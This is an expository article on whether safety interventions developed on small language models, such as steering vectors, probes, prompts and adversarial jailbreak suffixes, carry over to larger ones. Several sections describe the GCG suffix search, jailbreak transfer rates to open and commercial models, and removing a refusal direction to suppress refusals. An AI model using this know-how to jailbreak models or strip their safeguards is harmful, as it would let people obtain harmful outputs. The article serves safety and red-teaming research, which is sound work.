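# When safety interventions tuned on small models carry over to larger ones

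## What it means for a small-model result to carry over

Safety researchers often develop an intervention on a small language model and then use it, or rebuild it, on a larger one. An intervention here is anything that changes how a model behaves or monitors what it computes, such as a line of text in the input, a vector added to the model's internal state, a classifier that reads that state, or a way of training the model. This sometimes works very well and sometimes fails completely. People are confused about which to expect partly because "carries over" can refer to at least three different claims.

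The usual reason for starting with small models is that experiments on them take fewer resources. A team might be able to run hundreds of experiments on a model with 2 billion parameters (roughly, adjustable numbers) but few or none on the model it will deploy. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measure the compute needed to build one kind of monitor as the model's parameters times the number of labelled examples. By that measure, one experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 35 on the small one with the same number of examples. They also say that each new model needs its own monitor, and that a safety team cannot tell how many labels will be enough without running many experiments. Some work uses only small models. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests a safety-training method on four models with nominal sizes of 1 to 2 billion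 parameters, and gives "resource efficiency" as the reason for choosing them.

Researchers tune an intervention on the source model and then use it on the target model. A proxy model is a small model they study in place of a larger one because it is cheaper or easier to access.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The tokenizer, a fixed program with a fixed vocabulary, splits the text into tokens. The rest of the computation depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size, or scale, is its number of parameters. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) lists exact counts for two models in Google's Gemma 2 series, 2,614,636,800 for the one called 2B and 9,242,164,736 for the one called 9B.

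Most of a model's parameters are in its layers, of which the 2B Gemma has 26 and the 9B has 42. Each layer receives a vector for every token, called the activation, adds something to it and passes it on. The activation's length depends on the model's design, and is 2,304 numbers in the 2B and 3,584 in the 9B. Both Gemmas use the same vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. Models from other developers differ in both activation length and vocabulary. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) lists an activation length of 3,072 and a vocabulary of 32,064 for Phi-3 mini, and 4,096 and 128,000 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

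Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Post-training turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests (refusal). A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers often publish the models from both stages. For instance, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. A model family is a group of models like these, which come from one developer and share a design, a tokenizer and much of their training data.

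### The things that researchers move

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish and found by automated search, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The standard score for a suffix is its attack success rate, which *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) defines as the fraction of tried prompts that the suffix jailbreaks.

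A prompt is also text, but it is meant to instruct the model, whether a person wrote it or a search produced it. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) uses short safety reminders for reasoning models and reports higher safety scores on models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and on two others.

Researchers multiply a steering vector by some strength and add it to a model's activations at a chosen layer to make a behaviour more or less likely. They usually compute the vector by running two contrasting sets of inputs through the model, averaging the activations for each set and subtracting one average from the other. If one set holds harmful requests and the other harmless ones, the harmful average minus the harmless average is the refusal direction. Subtracting it from the activations makes refusals rarer, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

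A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations without changing them. It is usually linear, which means it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and sums the results. A high total means that some property, such as deception, is probably present.

Unlike the other four, a training method is a recipe (data, an objective, settings). Applying it to a model produces a changed set of parameters that fits only that model.

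### Three claims under one phrase

A report that a safety intervention carried over from a small model to a large one may mean any of the following.

1. The object works unchanged. A researcher pastes the suffix or prompt into the target's input and sees the effect there too. Any model accepts any text, so for text this test is always open.
2. The object works after translation. Nobody can add a vector of length 2,304 to activations of length 3,584. Researchers first fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, often an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset), and send the vector through it.
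3. Only the procedure works. The team repeats the recipe on the target from scratch and gets a similar result, and no object moves at all. For a training method this is the ordinary meaning.

A vector may not carry over between two models even when they have the same width, so the mismatch in length is not the only obstacle. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves this with two toy networks that give the same output for every input. Network A turns an input x into an activation φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. Network B holds the same information in other coordinates. Its activation is Q⁻¹φ(x), for some invertible matrix Q, and its weights are Qᵀw, so the two Q's cancel in the output. Any change to the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount. But adding a vector δ to the activation changes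 A's output by w · δ and B's by w · Qδ, which generally differ.

Suppose Q is a random rotation and δ is the most effective vector of its length for A. Then the effect of pasting δ into B, as a fraction of its effect on A, averages zero and has variance 1/H, where H is the length of the activation. At H = 2,304 the standard deviation is 1/48, so the typical effect is about 2% of the original and is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. Yet B is no harder to steer than A. Translating the vector, by adding Q⁻¹δ in place of δ, moves B's output by exactly w · δ, and repeating the procedure on B from scratch would work equally well.

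Real models of equal width behave somewhat like this, except for close relatives. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and copied them unchanged between base, instruction-tuned and maths-specialised sibling models of the same width and depth. On a scale where 0 is the recipient's performance with no vectors and 1 is its performance with its own, the base model's vectors scored 0.94 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the 7B version of that model, vectors from the maths sibling scored −0.34, meaning it performed worse with them than with no vectors.

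Text, by contrast, can be given to a model of any size, but it may have no effect. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that suffixes tuned on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Repeating the search directly on the 13B model raised the attack success rate by only 4.0 percentage points on average, so the search procedure barely carried over either.

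Translating a direction from a small model to a larger one can work even when repeating the recipe on the larger model fails. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied harmful tool calls, in which a model asks to run an outside function, such as one that filters job applicants, for a harmful end. They estimated a direction in Qwen3.5-9B that makes such calls more frequent and mapped it into Qwen3.5-27B, where it raised the rate of harmful calls by 76.01 percentage points. A direction estimated with the same recipe on the 27B model itself raised the rate by only 0.88 points. This may be because the recipe weights activations by how often the model misbehaves, and a well-behaved model supplies too few examples of misbehavior. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the 9B model gave only two unsafe responses out of 2,560 on one validation set and still yielded a strong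 direction.

Wu and Wei's work is a clear example of only the procedure carrying over, because each probe is used only on the model it was trained on. They trained probes by the same recipes on 20 models from five families and found that probe error falls in a regular way as models grow. (Error here is 1 minus the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) A formula fitted on a family's smaller models predicts the error at the next size to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A team could use these predictions to plan a monitor for a larger model.

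### Across sizes and across families

Interventions should carry over more easily between sizes of one model family than between different families. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that when two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map links their activations. They tested this by steering Gemma 2 9B with vectors from Gemma 2 2B. Shared data gives both models the same patterns to learn, and a shared tokenizer helps partly because it splits a sentence into the same pieces for both, so a researcher can pair up their activations token by token. Bello and colleagues name tokenization as a major obstacle to working across families.

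Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, pair activations only at the last token of each text, which lets them fit maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. All three models have between 8 and 12 billion parameters, so the result is evidence about transfer between model families but has little bearing on transfer across a large difference in size. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used a steering direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to shorten the written reasoning of other models in the same family, the largest of which has 235 billion parameters, about 138 times as many. Neither experiment supports a claim about transfer from one developer's small model to another developer's very large one.

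A family name is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The Llama2 suffixes failed inside one family. The two Gemma 2 models share a tokenizer, but the 2B saw 2 trillion tokens in pretraining and the 9B saw 8 trillion. Between families even the trends differ: in Wu and Wei's data, each doubling of model size multiplies probe error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by only 0.93 for Ministral-3. (Researchers have measures of how similar two models' activations are, which may be a better guide than the name.)

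The direction of transfer also matters. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreak suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. Qwen was also easier to jailbreak with its own suffixes than Llama was with its own, so the asymmetry may depend more on the target model than on the source of the suffixes.

### Measuring against the native baseline

If a translated vector has a small effect, the translation may have lost something, or the target may be hard to steer with any vector. The standard yardstick is therefore the effect of the target's own vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports results for vectors moved between test settings inside one model. A moved vector's effect closely tracked how strongly the receiving setting responded to its own vector (a correlation of 0.87 across types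 of cue and 0.97 across datasets), but hardly tracked the response in the setting the vector came from (0.11 and 0.22).

So researchers build the same kind of intervention directly on the target, the native baseline, and divide:

ratio = effect of the transferred object on the target ÷ effect of the native baseline on the target

In an invented example, a 9-billion-parameter model flatters the user in 60% of its answers. A steering vector built on that model reduces this to 20%, an effect of 40 percentage points. A vector translated from a 2-billion-parameter model reduces it to 30%, an effect of 30 points. The transferred vector therefore has 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, or three quarters, of the native vector's effect.

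A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, so if its score were simply divided by a native probe's 0.97, it would seem to keep about half the performance. Sadeghi and Becker therefore subtract 0.5 from both scores before dividing. On that measure, their translated probes kept 81–91% of the native performance, while translated steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native effect.

A translated direction has to be compared with a native one built by the same method, and this is easy to get wrong. On Qwen3-8B, Vitenko's translated direction cut output length by 31.9%, against 26.7% for a direction built on the 8B model, a ratio of 1.19. But the translated direction came from edited text descriptions of activations, while the native one was a plain difference of averages. Vitenko also translated a difference of averages from the small model, which cut length by 22.0%, a ratio of 0.82. The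 higher ratio is still useful in practice because it shows that the translated direction beat one a team could have built directly on the larger model, but it is not evidence that translation loses nothing.

The ratio breaks down when the native effect is close to zero. Suppose that in the invented example the native vector had moved the rate of flattery from 60% to 59%, and the translated one from 60% to 57%. The ratio is now 3, for a vector that does almost nothing. If a rerun put the native figure at 61%, the ratio would be −3. *PRISM* supplies a real case, with effects as changes in the rate of harmful tool calls, in percentage points:

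| Target model | Transferred direction | Native direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +76.01 | +0.88 | 86 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +3.62 | +7.38 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +27.50 | +76.82 | 0.36 |

The ratio of 86 reflects a failed baseline more than outstanding transfer, and averaging the column would give 29, which isn't representative of any of the three models. The Llama2 suffixes have a milder version of the same problem. Their native effect is 4.0 points, so a transferred suffix that also gained 4 points would have a perfect ratio of 1 but be nearly useless.

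A steering ratio also depends on the steering strength. For Llama-3.1-70B, Bonás and colleagues applied the native direction at twice the strength of the transferred one, having selected each strength separately. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares two uses of the same model, ordinary chat and tool-using agent, instead of two models. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio of effects was above 1 at one strength and below 1 at another. For OLMo-2-7B, it went from 3.877 to 0.590. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the two raw effects and the strength used for each.

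## Choosing a small model to stand in for a large one

A team that plans to deploy a 70-billion-parameter model can run its experiments on any of dozens of smaller open models. The smaller model may come from the target's family or from another developer, be half the target's size or a hundredth of it, and have similar post-training or none. How much these differences matter depends on what the team wants to transfer. Nobody can translate a prompt or a suffix from one model to another, so the two models need to be alike already if the team wants to transfer text. For steering vectors and probes, a map fitted between the two models can make up for many of the differences.

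### Whether the small model shows the behaviour at all

Some behaviours appear only above a certain model size, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers cannot study them on a proxy below that size. If a 1-billion-parameter model never misleads the user in some test, a prompt that discourages misleading answers and a useless prompt will both leave the rate at zero. Very common behaviours cause a similar problem. If a small model already refuses 98% of harmful requests, a safety prompt can raise that rate by at most 2 percentage points, and a team comparing ten prompts on that model will mostly be ranking noise. Testing the small model without the intervention first would reveal either problem.

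König and colleagues also argue that experiments on proxies alone can never establish that a result holds at a larger scale, so researchers need to run at least a few experiments on larger models. They use "proxy model" only for a small model trained with a scaled-down version of the target's own recipe. In one case they cite, developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. But several groups have found that such predictions hold only while the mix of pretraining data stays the same. A small model downloaded from another developer was almost certainly trained on a different mix, so successes like this one give little reason to trust it as a stand-in.

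Steering vectors seem to need less from the small model than prompts or training methods do. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) translated refusal directions between 11 instruction-tuned models. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, and adding its own refusal direction made it refuse just 20% of harmless ones, so they dropped it as a target but kept it as a source. With suitable prompts for fitting the maps between models, 97% of 500 runs reached at least 80% of the effect of the target's own direction. Only about 15 runs fell short, and 50 started from Mistral, so at least two thirds of Mistral's runs must have reached that threshold. Mistral's activations apparently separate harmful requests from harmless ones even though it seldom refuses, and a refusal direction needs only that separation. A researcher can tune a prompt or a training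 method only by watching the behaviour change.

### A measure of how similar two models are

A shared family name suggests that two models are alike, but researchers can also measure this. Mutual nearest-neighbour similarity compares two models by which inputs lie close together in each. The researcher runs the same prompts through both models and records one activation per prompt from each. Within each model, every prompt then gets a link to the k prompts whose activations lie nearest to its own. The score is:

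similarity = links found in both models ÷ distinct links found in either model

For example, suppose two models each link four prompts, A, B, C and D, to one neighbour each. The links are A→B, B→A, C→D and D→C in one model, and A→B, B→A, C→D and D→B in the other. The models share three of the five distinct links, so the similarity is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

The score is lower than the share of matching neighbours, which here is three in four. If a fraction p of each model's neighbours match the other's, the score is p ÷ (2 − p), so a score of 0.5 means that two thirds of the neighbours match. With 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours for each prompt, two models with unrelated activations would match on about one neighbour in a hundred and score about 0.005.

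The score depends only on the order of distances within each model, so the two models can have activations of different lengths, and rotating or rescaling one model's activations doesn't change the score. If the activations of Gupta and colleagues' two toy networks differ by a rotation, they score a perfect 1, but a steering vector copied unchanged from one network to the other typically does almost nothing. A high score therefore justifies trying to translate a vector, but not copying it unchanged.

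### Similarity and the transfer of jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether this measure predicts when a jailbreak for one model also works on another. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, giving 380 source-target pairs. Their benchmark applies 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 adversarial inputs. They drew ten responses to each input from every model, about two million in total, and another language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was.

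The ten responses were necessary because their scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one in five prompts. A single response could have made the same jailbreak look perfect or worthless.

A jailbreak's strength on the source model is the average of its ten scores on that model. It counts as succeeding on the target model if its highest of ten scores there is at least 0.5. For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then computed an AUROC, which is the chance that a jailbreak that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails. They averaged the AUROC over the two directions of transfer and compared it with the similarity of the two models. They measured similarity on 10,000 benign prompts, using 100 neighbours per prompt and activations from four fifths of the way through the layers. Harmful prompts would have mixed the effects of the models' refusal training into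 the measure.

No highly similar pair of models showed weak jailbreak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score doesn't guarantee that a jailbreak will work on only one of the models. Similarities above 0.5 were rare. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Making a pair more similar also increased transfer between the two models, which is evidence that similarity has a causal effect on transfer.

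The tighter relation among large models is weaker evidence than it appears. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs once both directions are averaged. Four of those pairs are within a family, so family could explain part of the trend. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relation look somewhat stronger than it is. Finally, the AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be high even when just five inputs ever break the target, if those five were also the strongest on the source.

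The suffixes that failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2 suggest that the measure is still a better guide than model family for a team that wants to tune text on a small model. It needs only benign prompts and no labels, but it does require access to the target model's activations. The experiment also did not include prompts meant to make a model safer.

### Family and size gap when a map does the translating

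For steering vectors and probes, family and size gap seem to matter much less if researchers fit the map on the right prompts. Armstrong and colleagues studied 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When the maps' data included ordinary questions and as few as 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, translated refusal directions had on average 102% of the native effect. The average was the same within and across families, and it did not depend on the size gap. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B had 101% of the native effect on Llama-3.1-70B, and one translated from the 70B model to the 1B model had 96%. With ordinary questions alone, the average over all pairs fell to 54%.

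The choice of source model matters again when a researcher doesn't know in advance which prompts are relevant to the behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues rank the candidate sources without labels. On ordinary prompts, they replace the target's activations with ones translated from the source and measure how much the target's next-token probabilities change. The source that changes them least is usually a good choice. Choosing that source for each target raised the average effect from 54% to 67% of the native effect, while choosing the best source with hindsight would have given 80%.

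Refusal may be an unusually easy case. Bonás and colleagues translated directions for harmful tool calls between pairs of models from the same family, and the directions still had very uneven effects.

When only the procedure has to carry over, a team should probably use several small models from one family, since a single model cannot reveal a trend. For example, Wu and Wei fitted formulas to predict probe error. The formulas also predict whether collecting more labels or moving to a larger model is the cheaper way to reach a given error, and these predictions were correct in 73% of cases.

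### Whether safety follows size

The evidence from 2026 does not show that larger models are generally safer or generally less safe than smaller ones. A larger model could be safer because it understands requests better, or less safe because it can do more with them.

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of prompts, with and without attacks. They found no consistent relation between size and safety. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family, but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families and among the models that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its R1 model. Some of these trends rest on very few models, with only two sizes each for Gemma and GPT-OSS.

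Another test reversed the Gemma trend. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used a language model to write new adversarial prompts from records of real AI incidents, so no model could have seen them in training. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 handled 93.8% of them acceptably and the 27-billion-parameter one 85.5%, so the failure rate more than doubled. On older, fixed benchmarks the gap between the Gemma 3 models was 1.1 points, because nearly all scores are close to the maximum. The new benchmark favours prompts on which a panel of other models disagreed, which probably widens gaps between models in general. It is not obvious why this would help the small Gemma, though a small model may sometimes look safe because it fails to follow an elaborate prompt.

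*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, with 46 tests run on 121 models. Within families whose members share the same post-training, overall scores rose steeply up to about 4 billion parameters and then flattened. Qwen3.5 scored 59.0 out of 100 at 0.8 billion parameters and 73.4 at 4 billion, but gained only about 3 more points by 27 billion. The overall score includes factual accuracy and the security of generated code, so the early rise may partly reflect general ability. Still, the rise is a reason to be wary of using models below 4 billion parameters as proxies.

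Above that size, post-training had a larger effect than parameter count. The two published versions of Qwen3-Next, one for following instructions and one for extended reasoning, start from the same base model, but Li and colleagues found that they differed significantly in safety. They also compared Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct before and after distillation, a form of post-training in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Under one kind of attack, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. In the *aiXamine* tests, distillation from R1 lowered one model's score for robustness to reworded inputs from 56.9 to 2.6 without changing its size or design.

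The *aiXamine* experiments also compared four distilled models, two built on a Llama and two on a Qwen, with the models they started from. Deniz and colleagues gave each pair 50 adversarial prompts and compared their last-layer activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After distillation from R1, the average similarity was 0.094 for the Llama and 0.069 for the Qwen. After another distillation method, the averages were 0.834 and 0.532. So a proxy can have the same design and starting parameters as its target and still have almost unrelated last-layer activations.

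That would probably ruin a vector copied unchanged, but a map might still link the two models, as it does for networks that differ by a rotation. Armstrong and colleagues found such maps between instruction-tuned models and models with only pretraining. With suitable prompts, translated tools for identifying truthful answers and reading sentiment kept 93–101% of the native effect. A tool for identifying correct answers to science questions kept 61–92%.

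A team that picks a proxy by size alone learns little about how the proxy's safety compares with the target's. In the *SSP-Bench* results, a defence tuned on the smallest Gemma 3 model would have had less than half as many failures to fix as one tuned on the largest. It would be more useful to pick the proxy that most closely matches the target's post-training and its failure rate on the relevant test before any defence is applied, even if another model is closer in size.

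### The proposal for public "analog" models

Developers usually keep the weights of their most capable models private, so outsiders often have no small model with matching data and post-training. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a law requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model (one of the most capable) to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's parameters, the same or a closely matching design, and the same training data and objectives. It would be post-trained by distillation from the frontier model, and anyone could download its weights under a permissive licence.

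Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Of this, $70,053 pays for 5,700 GPU-hours of training from scratch. That seems too low if the analog must be trained on the same data as the large model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. At a sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak rate of an Nvidia H100 chip, 5,700 hours would cover some 430 billion tokens for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion. Training the analog on that many would cost at least $1.3 million at the same price per GPU-hour, which is still only 1–2% of the frontier training cost that their estimate implies.

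The strongest argument for analogs is that they would match the target in design, data and post-training. The evidence that small-model results carry over such a large size gap has also improved since the proposal appeared. Upadhyay and colleagues cited steering vectors moved into models of at most 8 billion parameters. A refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B worked fully on a 70-billion-parameter model, and the source has about 1.4% of the target's parameters. Vitenko's 1.7-billion-parameter source had 0.7% of its target's parameters. Both percentages fall within the proposed range.

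Another part of their evidence does not hold up. They state that labels from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 let GPT-4 recover over 90% of its performance on three benchmarks, MMLU, APPS and TruthfulQA. The experiment they cite is by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones. The original differs from this account in several ways:

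- The weak teacher was a small model from the GPT-4 series with roughly GPT-2's level of ability. The series does not include GPT-2 itself.
- The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles and the prediction of which ChatGPT answers people prefer. None of the three named benchmarks is among the 22 datasets.
- On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap with plain fine-tuning, and nearly 80% with an added training term that rewards confident disagreement with the teacher. On the preference task, strong models usually recovered only about 10%.

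The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's gain over its teacher, divided by the gap between the teacher and the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60, the student 84 and the strong model with correct labels 90. The PGR is (84 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 80%, while the student's score is 84 ÷ 90 = 93% of the score with correct labels. Confusing these two measures might explain the figure of over 90%, though the teacher alone would already have 67% by the second measure. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the same work, reports that the resulting model typically performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is impressive given the teacher but well short of GPT-4. This result is evidence about labels from a small model and has little bearing on whether a vector or probe from one would carry over.

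Upadhyay and colleagues answer several objections. They would protect trade secrets and revenue by capping the analog's size and letting laboratories withhold details of their data and methods. They also admit that behaviours unique to frontier models may not appear in analogs. This is the threshold problem again, and no release rule can solve it. In response, they ask for continuous testing and regular policy reviews.

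Requiring analogs to be distilled could make them less faithful, because distillation often weakened safety in the 2026 tests. This objection is serious, but the problem may be avoidable. Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse in robustness to a missing step, in which the student generates its own text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. DeepSeek's distillation omitted this step because the teacher and student had different vocabularies. An analog could avoid that mismatch by using its parent's tokenizer.

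Misuse is harder to deal with. The proposal relies on the delay of up to three months and on a security evaluation before release. But an analog is designed to be similar to its parent, and Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks carried over well between similar models. The similarity that would make an analog useful to safety researchers would therefore also make it useful to attackers, even after a delay.

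Unlike attackers with a text jailbreak, safety researchers would also need the frontier model's activations to fit a map, and only its developer has those. The developer can often build the tool directly on the frontier model instead. In tests by Armstrong and colleagues, refusal directions built on the target model from 16 prompts of each kind had 97% of the full native effect, compared with 103% for translated ones. Analogs would therefore help most with tools that need many labels, or that the developer would not have thought of. Even then, the developer would have to try these tools on the frontier model, and its duties under the proposal cover only publishing the analog and reporting on it.

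## Carrying over adversarial suffixes

Published results on whether adversarial suffixes carry over between models range from "nearly always" to "never". The answer matters to defenders because the usual search for a suffix needs the model's parameters, which outsiders lack for most frontier models, and takes less compute on a small model. If suffixes found on small open models also worked on large ones, a safety team could collect them on the small model and use them to test the large one. Attackers could do the same, so a developer would gain little protection from keeping its parameters private.

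Testing a model with an adversarial suffix found on another model can prove that the target is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. If the suffix fails, the team has learned only that this one string doesn't work, and a search on the target itself might still find one that does.

Most of the experiments use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In outline, GCG starts with a suffix of filler text and repeatedly swaps tokens, keeping swaps that make the model more likely to open its reply by agreeing to the request. The search doesn't check whether the rest of the reply is harmful, so researchers need a separate judge to decide which suffixes succeeded.

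### From near-universal to inconsistent transfer

Zou and colleagues tuned suffixes on Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and reported that the suffixes nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. They also tuned suffixes on several small open models at once and tried them on commercial models, with success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Their detailed table gives lower rates for the OpenAI models, 86.6% and 46.9%, over 388 harmful requests. With no suffix, GPT-3.5 answered 1.8% of these requests and GPT-4 answered 8.0%.

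The table's figures count a request as answered if any of four suffixes works. The best single suffix tuned only on Vicuna models succeeded on about 34% of requests to each of the two OpenAI models and on none to Claude 2. The four suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. On GPT-4, three of them individually succeeded on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. If those successes had been independent, the three together would have covered about 65% of requests, but all four covered only 46.9%.

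Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes transferred partly because the source model, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Researchers working on image classifiers already knew that attacks transfer well from a model to others trained to imitate it. That would explain why GPT-3.5 was the easiest commercial target, and it fits Angell and colleagues' later finding that jailbreaks transfer better between similar models.

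A year later, Meade and colleagues tested transfer to 13 open models, using the same combinations of source models, and found it inconsistent. They tuned three suffixes per combination and measured the gain, the attack success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it. The suffixes had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B but failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the mean gain was zero. They also reported the failures between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Their test was easier than the original in one respect, because they scored the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had tuned them on.

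The two sets of results are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the original results using the original scoring, including transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Most of the difference seems to come from the judge, the target models and how each group combined its runs.

The original scoring method searched each reply for a list of refusal phrases, such as apologies, and counted the attack as a success if it found none. A model that changes the subject or produces nonsense therefore counts as jailbroken. Meade and colleagues instead used Llama-Guard, a language model trained to classify replies as harmful or harmless. This is a better measure, though a reply that Llama-Guard labels harmful can still be useless to the attacker. They also used a more varied set of requests, because 25 of the original ones contained the word "bomb".

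The choice of target models probably mattered more. Of the open models in the retest, only Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had gone through preference training for safety, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Pythia-12B, one of the targets in the 2023 experiments, complied with nearly every request when the prompt simply told it to begin by agreeing, so a suffix that works on it has overcome little resistance.

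Preference training can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 had it and the suffixes still worked. But a model without it can look safe and still be easy to attack. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model to imitate the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat. Across five safety benchmarks, the imitating model gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of requests, compared with 1.0% for the preference-trained Starling model. Yet a search for adversarial suffixes broke the imitating model within the first few steps, while Starling was much harder to break. A team that chose a proxy by its failure rate on ordinary harmful requests could therefore badly misjudge how the target responds to suffixes.

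The number of runs also affects the results because the search depends heavily on luck. If three runs produce suffixes that work on 90%, 0% and 0% of requests, the best success rate is 90% but the average is 30%. In the 2023 experiments, a single suffix tuned on Llama2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of new requests to that model. When Meade and colleagues repeated this with three suffixes, the results varied widely. An average like theirs is the right measure of whether one run will produce a suffix that transfers. The best suffix matters more to a defender, since an attacker can keep trying and needs only one that works.

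After a 24-hour search, two of the three suffixes tuned on Llama2-13B-Chat had drawn no harmful replies to the requests used in tuning, so their failures on the 7B model in the retest are not really failures of transfer. To learn about transfer, researchers have to start with suffixes that work on the source model.

Later measurements are also mixed. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes tuned on Llama 2 succeeded on 9% of requests to Llama 2, 15.5% to GPT-3.5 and 17% to GPT-4. So suffixes that rarely work on the model they were tuned on can work more often on others, although GPT-4 may have answered some of those requests without any suffix.

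*AnchorRep* (2026) reports much higher transfer rates between closely related models. Suffixes tuned on Starling, a preference-trained descendant of OpenChat, worked on OpenChat for 73% of 100 requests. OpenChat had resisted suffixes from Vicuna, so its resistance depended on the source of the suffix. Suffixes from Mistral worked on NeuralChat, which is built on a Mistral model, for 72% of requests, but those from NeuralChat worked on Mistral for only 25%. Within three groups of models with a common architecture, the similarity of two models' activations had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the rate of transfer between them. This correlation is strong, but it excludes the models that did not fit into those groups. Similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain the gap between 72% and 25%.

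### What distinguishes suffixes that carry over

Ball and colleagues tried to explain suffix transfer in terms of a model's activations. They tested Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran the suffix search 100 times with different random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not tuned for, giving 990,000 observations per model. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time. Most of this work is about transfer between requests within one model, with only a small part on transfer between models.

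Let r be a model's refusal direction, a its activation at the end of a harmful request, and a′ its activation when the suffix follows the request. Ball and colleagues define three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity is a · r, which measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is a · r − a′ · r, or how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
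- Orthogonal shift is the length of the change from a to a′ after removing the part that lies along r. It measures how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

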